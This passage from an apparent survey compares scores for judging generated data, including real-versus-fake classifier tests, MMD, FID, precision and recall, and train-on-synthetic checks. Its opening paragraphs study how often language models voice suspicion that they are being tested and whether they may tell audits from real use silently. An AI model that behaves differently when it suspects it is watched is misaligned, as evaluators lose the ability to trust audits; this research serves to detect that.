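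Ranking models by how often they voice suspicion of a test can give the opposite order from ranking them by how well they identify tests when asked. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 13% of audits without reasoning, compared with 27% for Sonnet 4.5, but was slightly better at telling audits from real use when asked. In ordinary audits, Haiku 4.5 voiced more suspicion than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 but was much worse than either at picking out the audit from a pair.

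Rates of unprompted suspicion should also be compared with a baseline from real use. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 suspected a test in about 1% of real harmful requests. In Lim and Neo's study, the tested models voiced uncertainty about whether they were being tested in 5 of 900 audits, and a scan of 100 real sessions flagged one. These last two rates are compatible, but one flag in 100 sessions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%.

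Both measures depend on what the model writes. Kang and colleagues worry that a chat model's internal activations might distinguish real from simulated users, and that the model might respond to the difference without its text mentioning it. They recommend training the classifier on those activations, which would show whether the information is available to the model at all.

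## Other scores and what each one misses

Most of the results so far reduce a judge's verdicts to a single number. An evaluator can learn more than that from the same classifier, and several popular scores do without a real-versus-fake classifier altogether. Four faults from the earlier examples allow a comparison:

- **A wrong relationship.** Each column is right, but the columns do not vary together as they should, as when the generator swaps the gynaecology and urology wards.
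- **Mode dropping.** The generator never produces the 2% of patients on dialysis.
- **An invisible mark.** Every generated photograph has even brightness values at the same 64 pixels.
- **Memorisation.** The generator stores its 10,000 training records and replays them at random.

With a good enough classifier, plain accuracy detects the wrong relationship and the mark, but it barely changes because of the missing patients and often misses replayed records.

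### More from the same classifier

An evaluator can convert a classifier's output for each record into a density ratio, which physicists call a weight. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* recommends plotting the weights as a histogram. The generator produces kinds of record with weights far above 1 too rarely and those with weights far below 1 too often. The evaluator can then look for what the records with extreme weights have in common.

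The histogram has to include the real records as well as the generated ones. In the dialysis example, the generated data contain no dialysis patients, so the best classifier gives every generated record a weight of 0.98, which looks almost perfect. The dialysis patients appear only among the real records, where they make up 2% and have enormous weights. Reweighting cannot add the missing patients, because it can only change how much each generated record counts.

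Accuracy also averages two error rates that measure different things. Kapar and colleagues note that one can measure *fidelity*, or how realistic the generated records are, and the other *diversity*, or how much of the real data they cover. If many generated records pass as real, fidelity is high. If the classifier mistakes many real records for generated ones, the generator probably covers those kinds of record.

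At the usual threshold of 0.5, this reading can be badly wrong. The best classifier in the dialysis example mistakes 98% of the real records for generated ones, which is a fair measure of coverage. But it also catches every generated record, which suggests that none is realistic, when all are. The evaluator can avoid this problem by counting only verdicts where one source is at least twice as likely as the other. The classifier then identifies none of the generated records and 2% of the real ones, which is the correct diagnosis.

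Explanation tools show which columns the classifier relies on. Kapar and colleagues applied several of them to XGBoost classifiers trained on ten synthetic versions of the census table, all generated by TabSyn. One tool, *permutation importance*, shuffles one column of the test data and measures how much worse the classifier becomes. Age, working hours, schooling and the census weight (how many people a row stands for) were consistently among the most important.

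Plots of the classifier's average output for each value of a column gave more detail. TabSyn produced too few people in protective services, so the classifier tended to label such rows real. TabSyn produced the right number of people with an unknown occupation, but the classifier tended to label those rows synthetic, perhaps because they combined that occupation with other values in ways not found in the real table.

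Kapar and colleagues also searched for *counterfactuals*, small changes to a record that reverse the classifier's prediction. For the 17-year-old who had left school by the eighth grade, changing her schooling code from 4 to 8 and adjusting her census weight was enough. Changing her age to 22, her weekly working hours from 10 to 25, and her census weight also worked.

These tools help a developer fix a generator, but they explain the classifier rather than the data, so there is nothing to explain if the classifier is weak. Different tools can also give different explanations. One method attributed the prediction for the 17-year-old mostly to her age, while another, which accounted for links between columns, attributed it about equally to age and schooling.

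### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It compares how similar records are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. The user chooses a kernel k, a formula for similarity, and computes

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(fake, fake) − 2 × average k(real, fake)

where each average runs over pairs of different records. If the two distributions match, a generated record resembles the real ones as much as they resemble each other, and the expected result is zero.

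The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. With the product k(x, y) = xy, the formula for a single column reduces to the squared difference between the two averages, so, like a logistic regression, it misses any difference that leaves the averages equal. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance² / 2σ²), for which the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

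Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel has a bandwidth σ, which sets how far apart two records can be and still count as similar. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.5 apart, MMD² is 0.047 with σ = 1, 0.002 with σ = 10 and 0.009 with σ = 0.1. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between records, which is close to 1 here. Unlike an accuracy of 0.6, an MMD value has no meaning on its own, so evaluators compare it with the MMD between two real samples or shuffle the real and fake labels to get a p-value.

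The Gaussian kernel can detect when the relationship between columns is wrong, but Bischoff and colleagues show that other columns can easily hide a difference in one. They shifted one column of a normal distribution by one standard deviation and increased the number of columns from 5 to 1,000. With 10,000 samples, only the real-versus-fake test consistently detected the shift. The MMD was at a disadvantage because it used the same bandwidth throughout.

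MMD barely detects mode dropping. If the real data are 98% ordinary patients and 2% dialysis patients, and the generated data are all ordinary patients, MMD² is 0.02², or 0.0004, times its value between the two groups. MMD also misses the invisible mark, because rounding 64 brightness values to even numbers moves a photograph by at most 8 levels in straight-line distance, while two different photographs are usually thousands of levels apart. It misses replayed training records too, because they are real records and so are about as similar to fresh ones as any other real sample.

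### Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the standard score for images. The evaluator passes the real and generated images through Inception, the older object-recognition network, which turns each image into 2,048 features. The evaluator then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set of features, and combines them:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

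With a single feature, the Fréchet inception distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.5 apart, it is 0.25.

The covariance matrix records how pairs of features vary together, so the formula can detect some faults that a logistic regression cannot. In the quadrant example, the Fréchet formula applied directly to x and y gives 0.45 instead of 0.

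FID misses relationships between features that leave the means and covariances unchanged. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) altered the features of real images in controlled ways and checked whether each score ranked a severe alteration as worse than a mild one. For linear relationships, FID was right in all 100 comparisons. For nonlinear relationships, where Chen had restored the original means and covariances, it was right in 45, no better than guessing. KID, a version of MMD computed on Inception features, was right in 61.

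Chen also adjusted 512 images of random noise until their features had the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a second set of 512 real photographs. KID was close to zero for both sets.

FID is also too high when computed from few images, because the estimated covariances are poor. This is why the two sets of real photographs scored 58.6 instead of 0. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains that the size of this bias depends on the generator, so FID can rank two generators in the wrong order even with equal numbers of samples. MMD and KID have unbiased estimates.

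FID does detect large missing groups. Chen dropped two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and used 200 images in each sample. FID detected the loss in 93% of trials and KID in 88%, but the real-versus-fake test detected it in only 15%. Even the best possible classifier could reach an accuracy of at most 0.60 here, and Chen's was a small network trained on part of a small sample. More data and a better classifier would probably narrow the gap, but with a few hundred images, FID or KID detects this fault better. Neither is likely to detect a missing group that makes up only 2% of the data.

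Memorisation improves FID, because evaluators usually compute it against the training images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) scored random images from the ImageNet training set as if they were generated. Against the full set of about 1.2 million, 10,000 images had an FID of 4.13 and 50,000 had 0.85. New photographs score 1.68, so a generator that copied 50,000 training images would score better than new photographs.

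FID almost certainly misses the 64 even pixels too. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore variations in texture and sharpness. The mark those pixels make is much fainter than such variations.

### Precision and recall

A single distance does not show whether a generator produces unrealistic samples or omits real ones. Precision and recall measure these faults separately. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) reports that researchers introduced them as a curve in 2018, and that most users came to prefer a pair of numbers from 2019 based on nearest neighbours.

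To compute precision, the evaluator draws a ball around each real sample, usually in the feature space of a pretrained network. The ball reaches to the sample's k-th nearest neighbour among the other real samples. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real samples that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated samples.

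For the hospital, recall should be about 0.98 and precision about 1 if dialysis patients lie far from everyone else. In practice, the balls are often too large. Vashist and colleagues constructed two clearly different pentagons of points for which precision and recall are both 1. The Fréchet distance between them is 0 because they have the same mean and covariance.

They also took 5,000 images, added noise to a compressed version of each and decoded the result. The images became visibly worse, but precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level. Each damaged image was a copy of a reference image and stayed inside the balls, which made the damage especially easy to miss. Precision and recall would miss the same kind of damage from a generator that reproduces its training images with some noise. An invisible mark moves an image much less than this noise did.

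The results also depend on k. Vashist and colleagues found that one generator's precision rose from 0.52 at k = 1 to 0.78 at k = 3 and 0.99 at k = 50. A perfect generator would not always score 1 either. With k = 1, real ImageNet images had a precision of 0.51 against other real images.

Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls with the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and from each real image to its nearest generated one. Those averages did rise as the noise grew. But a generator that copies the reference images would get the best possible score, zero.

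Later researchers have changed how the balls are drawn or counted. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores on simple artificial data where the right answer was known, and every score failed many of the checks. None reliably detected a large difference in one column when the many other columns matched, and none reliably told whole numbers from continuous ones, the distinction TabSyn got wrong in the schooling codes.

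They conclude that none of these scores can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, but accept that an imperfect score can be useful. Chen's results support their caution. Recall detected the two missing CIFAR-10 classes in 10% of trials. *Coverage*, a related score that counts how many balls around real samples contain a generated sample, detected them in 86%.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

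Many users want synthetic data to train a predictive model. The natural test is to choose a column to predict, train one model on the synthetic records and another on real data, and compare them on held-out real records. Researchers call this "train on synthetic, test on real", or machine-learning efficacy.

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari proposed two scores for image generators in 2018. *GAN-train* is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained on generated ones. It falls if the generator omits some kinds of image or produces them badly. *GAN-test* is the accuracy on generated images of a classifier trained on real ones. It shows whether the images are recognisable, but a generator that always produces the same good image of a cat can still score well. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals applied the GAN-train idea to ImageNet under the name *classification accuracy score*. Classifiers trained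 on images from BigGAN, then a leading generator, did far worse on real photographs than classifiers trained on real photographs, and FID did not predict which generators would score well.

A classifier can predict well even if it was trained on unrealistic data. Zein and Urvoy show this with "two moons", a standard toy dataset in which the points of two classes form interlocking crescents. A random forest trained on the real points had a test AUC of 99.9%. They then built a very unrealistic dataset whose points line both sides of the boundary between the classes, and a classifier trained on those points had a perfect test AUC.

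The same insensitivity appears on real tables. The encoding that cut XGBoost's AUC for CTGAN's Adult rows from 0.99 to 0.76 raised the predictive score of models trained on those rows only from 0.76 to 0.77, well within the margin of error. Models trained on real data scored 0.79. On a table of credit data, models trained on CTGAN's rows scored 0.92 or 0.93 with every encoding, higher than the 0.87 for real data, although XGBoost could still easily tell those rows from real ones.

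A developer who wanted to predict income from the Adult table gained almost nothing from the more realistic encoding, but that result covers only that task. The swapped wards would ruin a model that predicts the ward from the patient's sex and would not affect one that ignores both columns. The missing dialysis patients matter little to an average over all patients but a great deal to a model of kidney failure. A mark on every image doesn't help a model tell the classes apart, and replayed training records are as useful as the real ones.

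### Four distances on the same models

Bischoff and colleagues compared the real-versus-fake test, MMD and FID with the *sliced Wasserstein distance*. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points in one sample must move to match the other sample. Slicing makes it quick to compute by projecting the points onto many random lines and averaging the one-dimensional distances.

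In a comparison of nine image generators against ImageNet, FID and the other distances partly agreed on which generators were best but ranked them in different orders. FID also failed a simple check on real photographs, giving a larger distance between two sets without dogs than between a set with dogs and a set without. The other distances got this right.

In two scientific examples, the distances agreed on the better model but not on how good it was:

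- **Decision times.** Two models imitated how long monkeys take to make a decision. The real-versus-fake test scored the better one at about 0.5, but MMD and the sliced distance still found a difference from the real times.
- **Chest X-rays.** Two generators produced images, which Bischoff and colleagues compared through the features of a network specialised in X-rays. MMD, FID and the sliced distance placed the better generator close to the real images, but the classifier separated the two easily.

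The classifier was therefore the most lenient test on a single column of numbers and the strictest on 512 image features. With many features, it can add up small differences that a distance averages away. On the decision times, the classifier probably failed to learn, since the other distances showed a difference and the models' times were visibly more spread out than the real ones.

### The four faults side by side

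The table assumes a strong classifier and enough data for it to learn the fault.

| Score | Wrong relationship | Missing 2% of patients | Invisible mark | Replayed training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-versus-fake accuracy | Yes | Barely: 0.51 | Yes | Only with many generated records |
| Density-ratio weights, both samples | Yes, and shows where | Yes, as extreme weights | Yes | Only with many generated records |
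| Error rates, strict threshold | Yes | Yes, as low diversity | Yes | Only with many generated records |
| Explanation tools | Yes, and names the columns | Yes, and names the group | Yes, and shows the pixels | Little to explain |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Yes, if few other columns hide it | Barely | No | No |
| FID | Only if means or covariances change | Barely | Almost certainly not | No, and the score improves |
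| Precision and recall | Often not | Sometimes, through recall | No | No |
| Train on synthetic, test on real | Only if it affects the task | Only if it affects the task | No | No |

A test that ranks classifier scores instead of counting correct classifications, as Conformal C2ST does, would have the same answers in the table as plain accuracy. A data-copying test that measures distances to the training records is better for detecting memorisation than any score in the table.

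### Which score for which purpose

**Choosing between models.** The real-versus-fake test is of little use when a classifier perfectly separates every model's output from real data, which is common with images. KID can still rank the models, and its unbiased estimate makes it safer than FID when samples are small. Small differences in FID are weak evidence even with large samples. Vashist and colleagues found that one generator had a better FID than another (1.24 against 1.48) but a much worse Fréchet distance in the features of the newer network DINOv2 (213 against 139). Precision and recall, or coverage, can help explain why one model ranks below another. The evaluator should also compute each score between two real samples of the same size.

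If a hospital releasing synthetic data knows what its users will predict, training on the synthetic records and testing on real ones measures what they need more directly than any comparison of distributions. If it publishes the data for unknown uses, no list of tasks can cover them all, and the real-versus-fake test with a tuned classifier is the better general check. The weights and explanation tools then show what to repair, such as a missing group of patients. A release also needs a data-copying test, because copied patient records can score well on every other test.

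*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* recommends combining several checks to validate a scientific simulator. A generator of particle collisions can match the real data on average and still violate conservation of energy, so physicists check such laws directly. MMD gives an overall p-value, which FID does not, but a single number can miss a fault confined to a small region of the data. The classifier's weights are most useful here, because they show which collisions the generator gets wrong and by roughly what factor. Physicists can also use these weights to correct the simulated sample, except where the generator produces nothing.
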